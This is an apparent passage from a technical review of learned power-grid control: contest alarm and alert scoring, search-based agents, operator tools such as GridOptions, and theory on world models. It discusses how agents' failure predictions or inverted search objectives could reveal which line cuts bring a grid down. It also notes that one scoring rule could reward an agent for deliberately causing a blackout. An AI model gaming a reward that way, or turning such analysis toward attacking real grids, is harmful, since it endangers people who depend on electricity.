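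To decide which lines to leave disconnected, the team simulated the loss of each candidate line in a range of typical grid states. In each region, they chose the line whose loss led to the lowest peak loading on average. They could therefore rank lines by the harm their loss does using ordinary simulation, without a trained adversary or even a trained controller.

The team also trained models to predict which actions would keep the grid running 40 to 200 steps after it lost a line. Given one action after which the grid survived and one after which it failed, the models scored the first higher 57 to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Krame Kadurha and colleagues caution that this result applies to the models and data they tested, not to learned control in general.

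## Agents asked to say where they would fail: the 2021 alarms and 2023 alerts

The 2021 adversary had to find by trial which line cuts a controller could not survive. Designers can also build a controller to warn of these cuts itself, and RTE held two contests that scored agents on such warnings. In 2021, an agent had to predict when and roughly where it would fail. In 2023, it had to name the individual lines whose loss it might not survive, which is very nearly a list of the grid's weak points.

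### Alarms on a budget

The 2021 contest used the 36-substation grid, where the opponent could cut the same ten lines as in 2020. The organisers wanted agents that could assist a human operator, who needs to know when to take over. In their paper on the contest, Marot and colleagues describe dividing the grid into three areas. An agent could raise an alarm for an area at any step, and the alarm had no effect on the grid itself.

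To keep agents from raising alarms constantly, the organisers gave the imaginary operator a limited amount of attention. An agent had at most three units of attention, used one for each alarm and regained 1.5 a day, so replacing the unit used on a single alarm took 16 hours.

An agent that completed a scenario got an alarm score of 100. If the grid failed, an alarm counted only if the agent had raised it between 10 and 60 minutes earlier. The organisers considered a later alarm useless, because the operator would have no time to study the problem, and an earlier one too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes. An alarm raised *m* minutes before the failure scored

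100 × (1 − ((35 − *m*)/25)²) × F,

where F was 1 if the alarm named the right area and about two thirds if it didn't. (Marot and colleagues print this formula without the square, but the scores they report fit only the squared version.) If an agent raised several valid alarms, the best one counted, and if it raised none, it scored −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and operating cost the other 70%.

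If the grid fails at 6 p.m., an alarm at 5.25 for the right area scores 100. An alarm at 5.40 scores 64, or about 43 if it names the wrong area. An alarm at 5.55 is too late and scores −200, the same as raising no alarm. A false alarm loses no points directly, but an agent that raises three in the afternoon has no attention budget left for the evening, and scores −200 if the grid then fails.

This rule could reward an agent for causing a blackout. If an agent had raised an alarm 35 minutes ago and was going to lose the grid anyway, it would score 100 by failing immediately, but the alarm would expire if it held on for another half hour. To exploit this, the agent would have had to learn to bring the grid down at a chosen moment. Marot and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate failure in the scenarios that the two best agents lost.

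### Good timing, wrong place

The contest had 100 participants. The agent xd_silly won with 57.45 points, ahead of SupremaciaChina with 47.63. Each completed 16 of the 24 week-long test scenarios. An agent that completed 16 without raising any alarms would have had an alarm score of 0, because it would have scored 100 on each of those scenarios and −200 on each of the other eight. The winner's alarm score was about 52 and the runner-up's about 31, so both gained from their warnings.

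The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures and the runner-up before four. In six of the seven failures without a valid warning, the agent's best alarm came only ten minutes beforehand. Marot and colleagues say this often happened right after the opponent cut a high-voltage line.

The agents were much worse at predicting where the grid would fail. An alarm for the wrong area lost a third of its points, so the published scores show which alarms were right. Only one of the nine valid alarms was for the right area, while guessing among three areas would have got about three right. Nine alarms are too few to conclude that the agents did worse than guessing, but the results give no evidence that they knew where the grid was about to break.

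Most of the alarms were also false. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day and the runner-up 0.78, or roughly 80 and 105 alarms over all the days they kept the grid running, and each agent failed eight times. Some of the false alarms may not have been mistakes, since an agent could have been in real danger and then found a way out.

Even the good timing was partly luck. In two scenarios, both agents raised their last alarm about 35 minutes before the failure, the timing the rule was meant to encourage. But they had used up their attention budget, and Marot and colleagues think they would otherwise probably have raised another alarm later.

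### How the 2021 agents decided to raise an alarm

The winning agent used a neural network to predict how switching actions would change the spare capacity on each line. It used these predictions to search for sequences of up to four actions, then checked the best ones in the simulator. It raised an alarm only when a line was overloaded and no sequence it found would relieve the overload.

SupremaciaChina relied mainly on fixed rules that checked for overloads and disconnected lines. It also used a learned model to estimate how appropriate an alarm would be, and could raise one when the estimate passed 70%. In tests, the learned model improved the alarm score by only a few points.

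Both agents mostly reacted to trouble that anyone could already see in the line loadings. To find out whether an alarm could come earlier, Marot and colleagues tested two rules of their own on 24 month-long scenarios. Under the simpler rule, the agent raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. The extended rule also simulated the loss of each attackable line in advance, and raised an alarm if the loss would overload the grid badly enough. They combined each rule with the do-nothing agent and with an expert agent that chose its actions by simulation. No agent completed any of the scenarios, so the highest possible number of successful alarms was 24:

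| Alarm rule | Do-nothing agent | Expert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Line out and overload present | 14 | 10 |
| The same, plus simulated cuts | 21 | 13 |

The simulated cuts predicted most of the do-nothing agent's failures, because that agent never acts to change the outcome. The expert agent repairs some of the damage, so a cut that overloads the grid may not bring it down. The simple rule also wasted the expert agent's attention on problems it went on to solve. Predicting a good controller's failures therefore requires knowing both which cuts overload the grid and which of those overloads the controller can fix.

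### 2023: an alert for each line

In 2023, RTE and the Paris region held a contest on the 118-substation grid in which agents raised alerts on individual lines that the opponent could cut, rather than naming an area. An alert meant that the agent might not be able to keep the grid running if that line was lost.

Grid2Op's alert reward depends on the alerts the agent chooses at every step, before it finds out whether the opponent is about to attack. If the opponent cuts a line, the game checks whether the agent had an alert on that line and whether the grid survives the next 12 steps (one hour).

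The three-substation grid can illustrate the rule. Suppose demand at C is 100 MW, of which A produces two thirds and B one third. At that demand, A–C can supply C alone but B–C cannot, so the agent should raise an alert on A–C and none on B–C. With Grid2Op's default values, it receives

| | Opponent cuts A–C, grid fails | Opponent cuts B–C, grid survives |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on the line | +2 (correct warning) | −1 (false warning) |
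| No alert on the line | −10 (missed warning) | +1 (rightly silent) |

An alert on a line that the opponent does not attack has no effect on the reward. The contest scored alerts with a separate function, so its points may have been different.

The default values also determine how sure an agent should be before it raises an alert. If *p* is the probability that the agent fails after losing a certain line, its average reward when the opponent cuts that line is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) if it raised an alert and (1 − *p*) − 10*p* if it did not. The alert is better whenever *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore raise alerts on many lines whose loss it would probably survive.

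The rule also handles combined attacks crudely. The opponent in this contest could cut three lines at once. If the grid then fails, the reward rises evenly with the number of those lines that had an alert, from −10 for none to +2 for all three, so an agent with alerts on two gets −2. But losing the third line may have been dangerous only because the other two were out, and the agent cannot report this because alerts don't cover combinations of lines.

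### A list that needs no learning

Grid2Op (2023) includes an example agent that raises alerts without having learned anything. At every step, it

1. simulates the loss of each attackable line, together with the action it is about to take,
2. ranks the lines by how many overloads their loss would cause, and then by the highest resulting loading,
3. raises alerts on the worst 30% of the lines, leaving out any whose loss keeps every line below 99% of its limit.

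This agent produces a new list of dangerous cuts every five minutes, using one simulation per line. The part that runs the grid only reconnects lines by default, so an agent can produce such a list without being good at control.

The simulation looks only one step ahead, while the alert reward covers the whole hour after a cut. The example agent doesn't predict what its controller will do in that hour. This may not matter much with a weak controller, but with a strong one the list will include many cuts that the controller could repair. Marot and colleagues had the same problem with their expert agent in 2021. A learned predictor could do better than the simulation by learning which cuts its own controller usually survives.

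### Artelys and the alerts that decided the contest

The company Artelys won the Paris-region contest. The scoring code in Grid2Op (2023) gives 60% of the weight to operating cost, 25% to the alerts and 15% to the use of renewable power. These were the final scores of the top three:

| Agent | Total | Operation | Renewables | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
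| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

Artelys's agent won because of its alerts. The runner-up scored higher on both other parts and would have won by about 2.9 points if the total had counted only those two, in the same proportion. The two agents ran the grid almost equally well, so Artelys's 12-point lead in the alert score probably comes from better warnings rather than fewer failures.

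Artelys' 2024 white paper *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* describes a controller made of several parts that acts only when necessary. A neural network, trained first by imitation and then by proximal policy optimisation, chooses from a shortened list of switching actions. If switching is not enough, an optimisation program adjusts generation. Another part returns the grid to its original configuration when conditions allow. The controller simulates its actions before carrying them out.

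Artelys does not explain how the agent chose its alerts. They may have come from a learned model, from simulated cuts like the example agent's, or from both. The alert score therefore shows that the whole system could partly predict its failures, but not that the trained network had learned which lines were critical.

The score doesn't show how accurate the alerts were, either. It can range from −300 to 100, and Artelys gives no counts of correct, missed or false alerts. Under Grid2Op's default reward, an agent that survives most attacks can earn many of its points by raising no alert, and Artelys notes that a perfect agent should never raise one.

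A second track of the contest tested whether agents could cope with a more realistic simulator. Artelys's agent lost about 7% of its score at first and recovered some of it after retraining. This track left out the alerts, so it did not test whether they would still have been right when the simulated grid behaved differently.

### The Delft contest had no alerts

TU Delft held a separate contest in the same year. It reused the 2022 grid and drew 90 registrations, but only 12 teams took part, according to the slides from the prize session, *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023). BYZ-UCSC won with 58.98 points, ahead of ACT SMART and Hybrid Agent.

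Grid2Op's documentation lists the Paris-region grid as the only one that supported alerts at the time, so the Delft agents cannot have given any. The winner had prepared for line cuts by searching for precautions before training, but the contest did not require it to predict which cuts would be fatal. Its result therefore doesn't show whether agents can foresee their own failures.

### Learning from 40,000 failures

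A separate program can also learn to predict when an agent will fail. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) reports about 40,000 failures from running three agents on the 118-substation grid, with 1,662 scenarios and ten random seeds. That is about 80% of runs, if every agent ran every scenario with every seed.

The researchers sorted the failures into five types and trained models to predict from the state of the grid whether an agent would fail in 25, 15 or 5 minutes. Under the 2021 contest rules, a warning 25 or 15 minutes ahead would have counted, but 5 minutes would have been too late. They also used the inputs that mattered most for the predictions to identify critical parts of the grid.

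This study extracted information about weak regions from agents without examining their internals, much as the organisers of the 2020 contest learned from the scenarios that no agent completed. The models were trained on failures, so their training data depended on agents that failed often.

These predictions concern a grid already heading for failure. Alerts are a harder problem because the line is still in service, so the agent has to anticipate both the cut and its own response. The modest results of Krame Kadurha and colleagues' prediction models suggest that it is difficult to learn how a cut will turn out hours later.

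### What an accurate list would contain

The 2023 alerts are the most direct evidence that a system built to keep a grid running can also identify where it would fail. If the alerts were accurate, they would form a list, updated every five minutes, of single cuts that the controller could not withstand. The organisers asked for this list to help operators, but an attacker could use it to choose a target. Getting the list would not require analysing the agent's neural network, because it would be part of the agent's normal output.

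Such a list is much narrower than a map of the grid's weak points, because a cut that defeats one agent may be easy for another to repair. A long list may therefore reflect a poor controller more than a fragile grid. As controllers improve, their lists should get shorter, until only the cuts that no switching or redispatching could repair remain.

The list also changes from hour to hour. In the three-substation grid, line A–C would be on it at a demand of 100 MW but not at 60 MW. The list covers only the lines that the organisers allowed the opponent to cut. An agent has no reason to learn about the others and had no way to report them in the contest.

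Researchers could measure how much a trained controller adds by comparing its alerts with those of Grid2Op's example agent, with the trained controller running the grid after each cut in both cases. If both sets of alerts predicted the controller's failures equally well, the information would come from the simulator. If the trained controller's alerts were clearly better, it would have learned something about its own limits that a one-step simulation cannot show.

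## Agents that search with a simulator, and tools for control rooms

Most contest agents combine a trained network with a simulator, so it is hard to tell which one an agent's knowledge of the grid comes from. This is easier to tell with agents that plan several moves ahead, because researchers can remove the network that guides the search and run the search without it. Grid operators have so far used search and simulation more than trained policies.

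### AlphaZero on a power grid

The Austrian company enliteAI won the 2022 contest on the 118-substation grid with an agent modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero looks ahead by building a tree of possible moves, and a neural network suggests which moves to examine first. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, describe how they adapted it. Each node in their tree is a state of the grid, and each branch from it is a switching action. The agent starts a search only when the grid is no longer safe, for instance when a line is above 98% of its limit. One search goes like this:

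1. The current state becomes the root of the tree, and the network gives each action a probability P.
2. The search moves down from the root. At every node it follows the action with the highest value of Q + c · P · √M / (1 + N), where Q is the average value found beyond that action so far, N is how often the search has tried it, M is the total number of tries at that node and c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have turned out well, and the second favours actions that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried.
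3. When the search reaches an untried action, the simulator calculates the result. If the grid is safe, the simulation runs on until a line is heavily loaded again, and that state becomes a new node. A blackout ends the branch.
4. The new node receives an estimated value, which the search averages into every node on the way back to the root.
5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has found enough states that follow a long safe period, or until a branch reaches the end of the week.
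6. The agent takes the action at the root whose branch keeps the grid running longest.

The estimate in step 4 comes from a hand-written formula that gives roughly *r*/(1 − γ), on the assumption that the current reward *r* will continue. The team also tried a learned value function, but it needed more training data and the agent did worse. They say this might change with more computing power.

The three-substation grid shows why looking ahead helps. Zetto and colleagues write the team's reward as exp(−*u* − 0.5*n*), where *n* is the number of disconnected lines. While no line is overloaded, *u* is the highest ρ minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. Otherwise it is the sum of ρ − 0.5 over the overloaded lines. Doing nothing then earns 0.53, opening A–B 0.40, opening B–C 0.25 and opening A–C 0.08. An agent that compared only these rewards would do nothing, because opening A–B adds a disconnected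 line, which lowers the reward. But in the search tree, every branch that keeps doing nothing soon ends in a blackout, while a branch that opens A–B in time continues.

The tree therefore contains failures as well as remedies. Dorfer and colleagues draw an example with both blackout nodes and nodes where the grid recovers, along with the actions that led to each. While it plans, such an agent has an explicit record of switching sequences that bring the grid down. Little of this record reaches the neural network, which trains by imitating the actions that the search finally chose and so doesn't learn what was wrong with the alternatives.

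### How much the network added

Dorfer and colleagues first used a brute-force search to cut nearly 73,000 topology actions to the 2,000 that it chose most often. They then tested several agents on 52 unseen weeks, each with ten different random seeds. The agents differed in how much they relied on the network and how much on the simulator:

| Agent | Steps survived | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
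| Does nothing | 19.2% | 9 ms |
| Takes the network's first choice without simulating it | 50.4% | 13 ms |
| Simulates all the listed actions, without the network | 61.1% | 153 ms |
| Simulates the network's top 25 | 65.3% | 34 ms |
| Changes generation only | 74.5% | 31 ms |
| Runs the full tree search and knows the future | 76.9% | 1,714 ms |
| Combines the network's top 5 with changes in generation | 82.1% | 53 ms |

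The simulator alone scored about 11 points higher than the network alone. Using both added another four points and took less than a quarter as long as using the simulator alone.

The four points are interesting because both agents chose the action that left the least congestion one step later. The agent that simulated the whole list could always find an action at least as good by that measure, yet it lost the grid sooner. Dorfer and colleagues conclude that successive switches depend on one another over longer periods. The network seems to have learned to leave out some actions that relieve the grid at first but cause trouble later. Baidu's policy may have learned this too, but here there is some evidence for it. The network only leaves these actions out of its top 25, along with many that do nothing useful, and does not label them as harmful.

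The result for the full tree search is an upper limit, because the search uses information about the future that a real agent would not have. The last agent in the table is the most practical. It needed about 396 MW of redispatching and curtailment (cutting the output of wind and solar plants) per step, compared with 988 MW for the agent that only changed generation.

### Search without a trained guide

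In August 2026, Zetto and colleagues tested how well the search works when learning does not guide it. They used the 14-substation grid and episodes of 8,064 steps, or four weeks:

| Agent | Average steps survived |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 847 |
| Basic proximal policy optimisation, switching only | 3,250 |
| Best policy trained without search | 7,403 |
| Search with neither a learned policy nor a learned value function | 7,220 |
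| Search with the 2022 agent's reward | 7,486 |
| Search with one point for every step survived | 7,937 |

Except in the first two rows, each result is the best reached during training, averaged over several runs. Taking the best result favors agents whose performance fluctuates. The 83-step gap between the best policy trained without search and the search with the 2022 reward is too small to mean much. The best search agent has a more convincing lead, but it trained for about 40 million steps, compared with about 100,000 for the best policy without search.

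In a direct comparison, the unguided search reached 7,220 steps and needed less training than a search guided by a learned policy, which reached 7,250. A third version, in which a network estimated action values, had competitive results but ran too slowly to be attractive.

The unguided version still trained a network on the choices that its search made, but the search found those choices using only the simulator and the rewards along the way. It also had the usual hand-written rules for reconnecting lines and restoring the reference topology. The grid is small, with 203 actions after duplicates are removed. On the 118-substation grid, an unguided search would have to spread the same number of simulations over far more branches.

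The network needed to observe only line loadings. With loadings alone the agent peaked at 7,340 steps, while agents that also observed connections, generation or voltages peaked between 7,285 and 7,328. The simulator already contains the connections and the electrical properties of every line, and it calculates what a switch will do, so the network doesn't have to work that out.

### A search can have any objective

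Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in the search and the physics-based rules than in the learned policy. If so, much of the agents' information about failure is also outside the policy. The grid model can calculate the effect of any switch, and the reward determines which effects the search looks for. They tested six rewards, including one for low energy losses and one that partly rewarded staying close to the reference topology. The method does not require a reward that favours a working grid, and with the opposite reward the same search would look for failures, as the learned adversary of 2021 did.

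The parts that come from training would help a search for the most damaging actions much less. The list of 2,000 actions contains switches that relieve congestion, and the network directs the search towards the best of them, so both would lead it away from the actions it is meant to find.

However, a neural network can be trained to approximate the simulator. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained one on simulated outcomes to predict the highest line loading after an action. On the 36-substation grid, their agent uses these predictions to pick the 512 safest of 66,978 actions, and a separate policy helps choose among them. The agent earned 94.6% of the reward of one that simulated every action, and took about 0.9 milliseconds per decision instead of 184.

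Unlike most of the contest policies, this network estimates the harm each action would do. Reversing its ranking would give a list of the switching actions it predicts will overload the grid. The quality of that list would depend on how many harmful actions were among the training examples. Even a perfect list would only reproduce what the simulator could calculate one step ahead, though the network would produce it much faster.

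### TenneT's GridOptions

Control rooms have begun to use software that suggests switching actions. The clearest case is GridOptions, built by TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* lists it among the first decision-support tools of its kind in operators' control rooms. GridOptions does not use reinforcement learning. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe a first version that covers nine substations and allows splits at up to three busbar couplers at once.

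The full method starts from TenneT's grid model and next-day forecasts. It calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations at every time step, both with the grid intact and after each single failure. It discards arrangements in which one failure would cut off part of the grid, then keeps those that stay within limits for the longest periods.

To plan the day, the tool treats each arrangement at each time as a point on a map. Each move between points carries a penalty based on line loading, the number of switches and how far the grid departs from its usual layout. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route through the day with the lowest total penalty. Changing the weights on these three factors gives different routes, and the tool selects 20 to 30 that differ from one another. TenneT's regular simulator then checks them with the full equations, and an operator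 decides which plan to use, if any.

Simple plans with few switches often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. But the full calculation was slow, and operators could not have studied a new set of unfamiliar plans every day. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist of plans, which TenneT and its operators would review about once a month. The tool calculated only how each plan on the list would work the next day. The contest teams had also arrived at short lists of switching actions, but people had to understand every action on TenneT's list.

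Later work at TenneT has also relied on optimisation. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from TenneT, Artelys and a Dutch university, divides the day into blocks of hours with the same topology. If there were 100 topologies to choose from, picking one for every hour would give 10⁴⁸ possible plans. If a plan changes topology at most three times in 24 hours, there are only 1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 = 2,048 ways to place the changes, and the best topology for each block can be found separately.

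On real data from a very congested day, the method found every optimal trade-off between loading and switching effort in under three minutes, not counting the time to calculate the flows. It found plans with few switches and no overloads that an evolutionary search had missed. The flows came from a linear approximation, so a plan could still fail on voltage or stability. Groeneveld and colleagues offer their result as a benchmark for learned agents, which otherwise have no exact answer to be compared with.

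### RTE's assistant and other operators' tools

RTE set out a plan in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) to give operators a single assistant instead of more separate applications. AI4REALNET, a European project whose partners include RTE and TenneT, is now developing such an assistant, called AINETUS, which uses reinforcement learning. It combines several trained agents with functions that predict when an agent will fail and an interface that shows operators suggestions they can adopt (Bessa, *AINETUS*, 2026).

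In February 2026, Bessa said the project was still testing the code and planned to integrate it on a virtual machine at RTE in April. This is a test installation and doesn't mean that RTE's control room relies on the agents. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that one of the assistant's two use cases is the move from simulation to real operation.

Two other projects have a similar purpose. Elia Group, which runs the Belgian high-voltage grid, has published the engine of its tool ToOp. According to Elia Group, the optimiser calculates power flows on graphics processors, checks the results with the full equations and proposes strategies to operators. According to danglive in *The Evolution of Grid Operations*, La Javaness, a company that took part in the 2023 Paris-region challenge, is turning its imitation-learning prototype into a dispatching assistant.

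Britain's system operator, NESO, surveyed the field for a project described in *Network Topology Optimisation*. It counted 13 operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with tools that were partly developed and operational. Most of the tools were confined to test environments or gave control rooms limited support, and only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning. No tool could handle thermal limits, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) likewise calls operators' use of topology control minimal.

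One reason is that academic tools leave out constraints operators cannot ignore. de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control*, summarise a study based on interviews with European operators. The neglected constraints it lists include N-1 security, voltage limits, coordination with neighbouring grids and whether a switch is feasible.

People still approve the switching in all of these tools whose workflow is public. GridOptions leaves the choice to the operator, and AINETUS and ToOp make suggestions. In enliteAI's demonstration, a tree search produces a ranked list of candidates in less than a second, and the operator tests them and confirms one. Automation has gone further in balancing supply and demand. Swissgrid describes an AI tool that activates reserve energy by itself while operators supervise, though this tool does not rearrange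 the grid.

### Moving a trained policy to another grid

A contest agent trains on one grid, but a real grid changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance or a new one enters service. There is little direct evidence on how such changes affect the performance of trained policies. Dogoulis and Cordy used an agent adapted from a 2023 winning solution as a baseline on the 118-substation grid. Using it on another grid would have required generating a new list of actions, which would have taken a huge amount of computing time.

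Graph neural networks, such as KAIST's, are the most obvious way to make policies easier to transfer between grids. They apply the same learned calculation at every point of the grid, so in principle one network can process grids of different sizes. The part that chooses actions is harder to transfer. Dogoulis and Cordy's network takes the grid as a graph, but it also learns a separate set of numbers for each action on its list. A different grid has different actions, and the network would have no learned numbers for them. Their tests on three grids therefore show that the training method can be reused on other grids, but don't show that a policy trained on one grid works on another.

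*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* is mainly about another difficulty, caused by busbars. In a graph like Dogoulis and Cordy's, the two busbars of a substation are separate points, and only power lines connect points. Once a substation is split, its two halves may be far apart in the graph, although a single switch could rejoin them. A graph neural network that passes information only along lines can easily fail to account for that switch.

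Agents handle some changes more easily. Dorfer and colleagues' neural network never encountered redispatching (changing generators' output) in training, yet it worked well with a program that did it. The network's first choice was the best one to combine with redispatching only 65% of the time, so the agent tried five. Artelys's 2023 agent also kept most of its score under a more realistic simulator, but this did not test it on a different grid.

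A search or optimisation program avoids most of this problem. When the grid changes, someone updates the model, and the next calculation uses the new version. But the computing time grows quickly with the number of substations, which is why GridOptions began with so few.

### What a deployed system would hold

A contest policy describes, at most, a test grid that anyone can download, while a control-room tool has a current model of a real network. GridOptions has the network's actual connections and limits, next-day forecasts of generation and demand, and a record of which equipment operators can switch remotely. It also has calculated results for the loss of each element in scope, which are needed to judge whether a plan is safe.

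This model would reveal much more about where a real grid is weak than a trained policy would, because someone who had it could calculate the effect of a failure without any trained agent. The policy alone is a neural network that turns a row of numbers into an output such as "action 1646", and interpreting that output would still require knowing which grid the numbers describe and what the action switches.

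Operators need such models whether or not they use AI. DataCentreNews UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (April 2026) reported that TenneT had deployed a platform that runs its grid calculations at least ten times faster than before. TenneT's control-room teams continuously run security studies, which under the N-1 rule must identify any single failure the grid could not withstand.

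## Does good control imply knowing where to cause failures?

Control rooms calculate which failures would be dangerous. A trained agent might acquire the same knowledge just by learning to keep a grid running. There is a short argument that a good enough agent must acquire it, but the argument requires all of the agent's estimates to be correct, which is a much stronger condition than running a grid well.

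### The argument from action values

If an agent earns one point for every step the grid survives, its action values estimate how many steps the grid will last after each action. If all the estimates are correct, the lowest-valued action on its list is the one that brings the grid down soonest, and anyone who could read the values could find it.

Discounting later rewards does not change the order. With γ = 0.99, surviving *N* steps is worth (1 − 0.99ᴺ)/0.01 points, so 900 and 850 steps are both worth about 100 points, 400 steps are worth 98, 20 steps are worth 18 and 5 steps are worth 5. Good actions are therefore hard to tell apart by their values, but disastrous ones are easy to distinguish.

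Real estimates come from experience, however, and a controller gets little experience of disasters. Take an agent with five actions in some state of the grid. The numbers are invented:

| Action | True survival (steps) | Agent's estimate | True rank | Agent's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 850 | 850 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 400 | 430 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 (rarely tried) | 20 | 200 | 4 | 5 |
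| 5 (never tried) | 5 | 450 | 5 | 3 |

The agent correctly takes action 1. It ranks action 4 last and action 5 third, although action 5 would end the episode four times as fast as action 4. An analyst who assumed that the two lowest-ranked actions were the most damaging would pick actions 3 and 4 and miss action 5, which does the most damage.

The mistake about action 5 persists because it doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If the estimate were 950, the agent would try the action, lose the grid in five steps and lower the estimate. At 450, the agent has no reason to try the action, because action 1 has a higher estimate. As long as the other four estimates stay below 900, the agent behaves perfectly with any of their 24 possible orders, only one of which is correct.

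Wider exploration would close this gap slowly. Suppose each try moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the actual outcome. A single try of action 5 drops it to fourth place. But the estimate for action 4 also falls as the agent tries it, so the agent needs 28 tries of each action before action 5 reaches the bottom. If the agent acts at random once in every 20 decisions, that takes about 2,800 decisions in this one state. With 70,000 actions, it would take 39 million. A neural network shortens the process by generalizing from similar actions and states, but this can also give an untried action an estimate of 450.

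An analyst with a simulator could rank the five actions correctly by running each one once from the same state. Geirina's 2019 agent trained on simulated scores for every action, but with less weight on the bad actions.

### Harm that the ranking leaves out

Even accurate value estimates cover only the actions on the agent's list, which designers usually shorten before training. On the 14-substation grid, Zetto and colleagues started with 405 actions and removed duplicates to reach 203. Two stricter filters left 142 and 82. An agent trained on the shortest list has no estimates for the other 121 distinct actions, some of which may be the most harmful. Training on the full list would close this gap if the agent also explored it widely. Keeping the results of the search that shortened the list would be easier, but those results come from the simulator, not the agent.

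Many agents have no action values to read. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which trained the learned adversary, tried both a value-based method and proximal policy optimisation for grid control. It chose proximal policy optimisation because it worked better, and notes that action values are hard to estimate when there are many states and actions. In the example above, a policy trained this way could give actions 3, 4 and 5 almost the same probability, near zero. Someone could train a separate network to estimate action values for the finished policy, but the training data would have to include the harmful actions, which again requires exploration or a simulator.

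Controllers and attackers also tend to act on the grid in different ways. The contest opponents and the learned adversary cut lines, while most agents learned mainly to rearrange busbars. A perfect ranking of bus splits doesn't directly show which line's loss would harm the grid most. The two kinds of action overlap a little, since some bus splits also stop the flow on a line. In Pan and colleagues' description of the task, a controller can even disconnect a line by attaching it to neither busbar. But an agent has little reason to learn about such moves when they only do harm.

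Training under attack helps here because the agent has to learn how well it can do after losing a line. An analyst could simulate each cut and check the value the agent assigns to the resulting state. This would be reliable only for lines that the attacker had cut in training, which in the 2020 contest were ten of the 59. Pan and colleagues found it difficult to train an agent under attack from the start, so they began with one that could already run the grid.

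The damage from a cut depends on what the controller does next. An action value is based on the assumption that the agent will act as well as it can afterwards, whereas an attacker would follow one harmful move with another. In the three-substation grid, with a demand of 60 MW met by 40 MW from A and 20 MW from B, opening any one of the three lines does no harm, so every action has full value and none ranks as worst. But opening any two lines ends the game, because a generator or the load loses its last connection. An analyst could find this in the agent's values only by looking at the states that follow the first cut, which a good controller would seldom visit. An agent trained to attack, as in 2021, learns about such sequences directly.

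Finally, survival time is a poor measure of damage. If action 5 cut off one small load after five steps and action 4 blacked out the entire grid after 20, action 4 would do more damage, but the agent would score worse with action 5. Pan and colleagues note that the cost of a blackout depends on how much demand goes unserved, but their reward is zero for every blackout. An agent could learn the difference only from a reward that counted the lost demand.

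### What an adaptable agent must have learned

These gaps come from how particular agents are built. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems about what an analyst could reconstruct from a successful agent's choices, however the agent was built.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to cope with enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so it can predict the effects of changing one of them.

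To see how the reconstruction works, suppose an agent must decide whether to warn of an overload. It earns a point for a correct warning, loses one for a false warning and gets nothing for silence, so it should warn when the chance of an overload is above 50%. The analyst knows that this chance is 20% on a mild day but doesn't know what it is on a very cold one. She tells the agent how likely cold weather is, and raises that probability until the agent starts to warn. If it starts when cold weather is 50% likely, the chance of an overload on a cold day must be 80%, because the average of 20% and 80% is the 50% at which the agent should start to warn.

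Richens and Everitt show that, with enough changes of this kind, an analyst can recover every causal link and every probability that affects the agent's result. If the agent is good but not perfect, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weaker links. They also prove that a causal model is enough to find the best policy for any objective. Such a model would therefore be as useful for causing blackouts as for preventing them.

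The theorem, as Richens and Everitt prove it, does not apply to the contest agents. It assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a program classifies images. They give Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, as an example of what this excludes. A grid agent violates the assumption because its switching changes the power flows.

Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They prove the result for agents whose actions affect their environment, including some that make a series of decisions with incomplete information. They also identify conditions under which the model recovered from one robust agent is enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

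Even with this extension, the agent has to be robust in Richens and Everitt's sense, which means doing well after any local change (one that fixes or shifts a single variable without regard to the others) and after random mixtures of such changes. On a grid, these would include changes to the demand at each load, the output of each generator and the state of each line. The contest agents faced much less variety, and even the best of them often lost the grid. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. By that reasoning, Baidu's agent may contain part of a causal model, but the theorem does not establish whether that part includes the critical lines.

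### What an agent with many goals must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Their agent is given a goal, such as reaching a certain state or reaching several in order. If it does nearly as well as possible on enough goals with several steps, an analyst can use its choices to extract a predictive model of the environment, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action.

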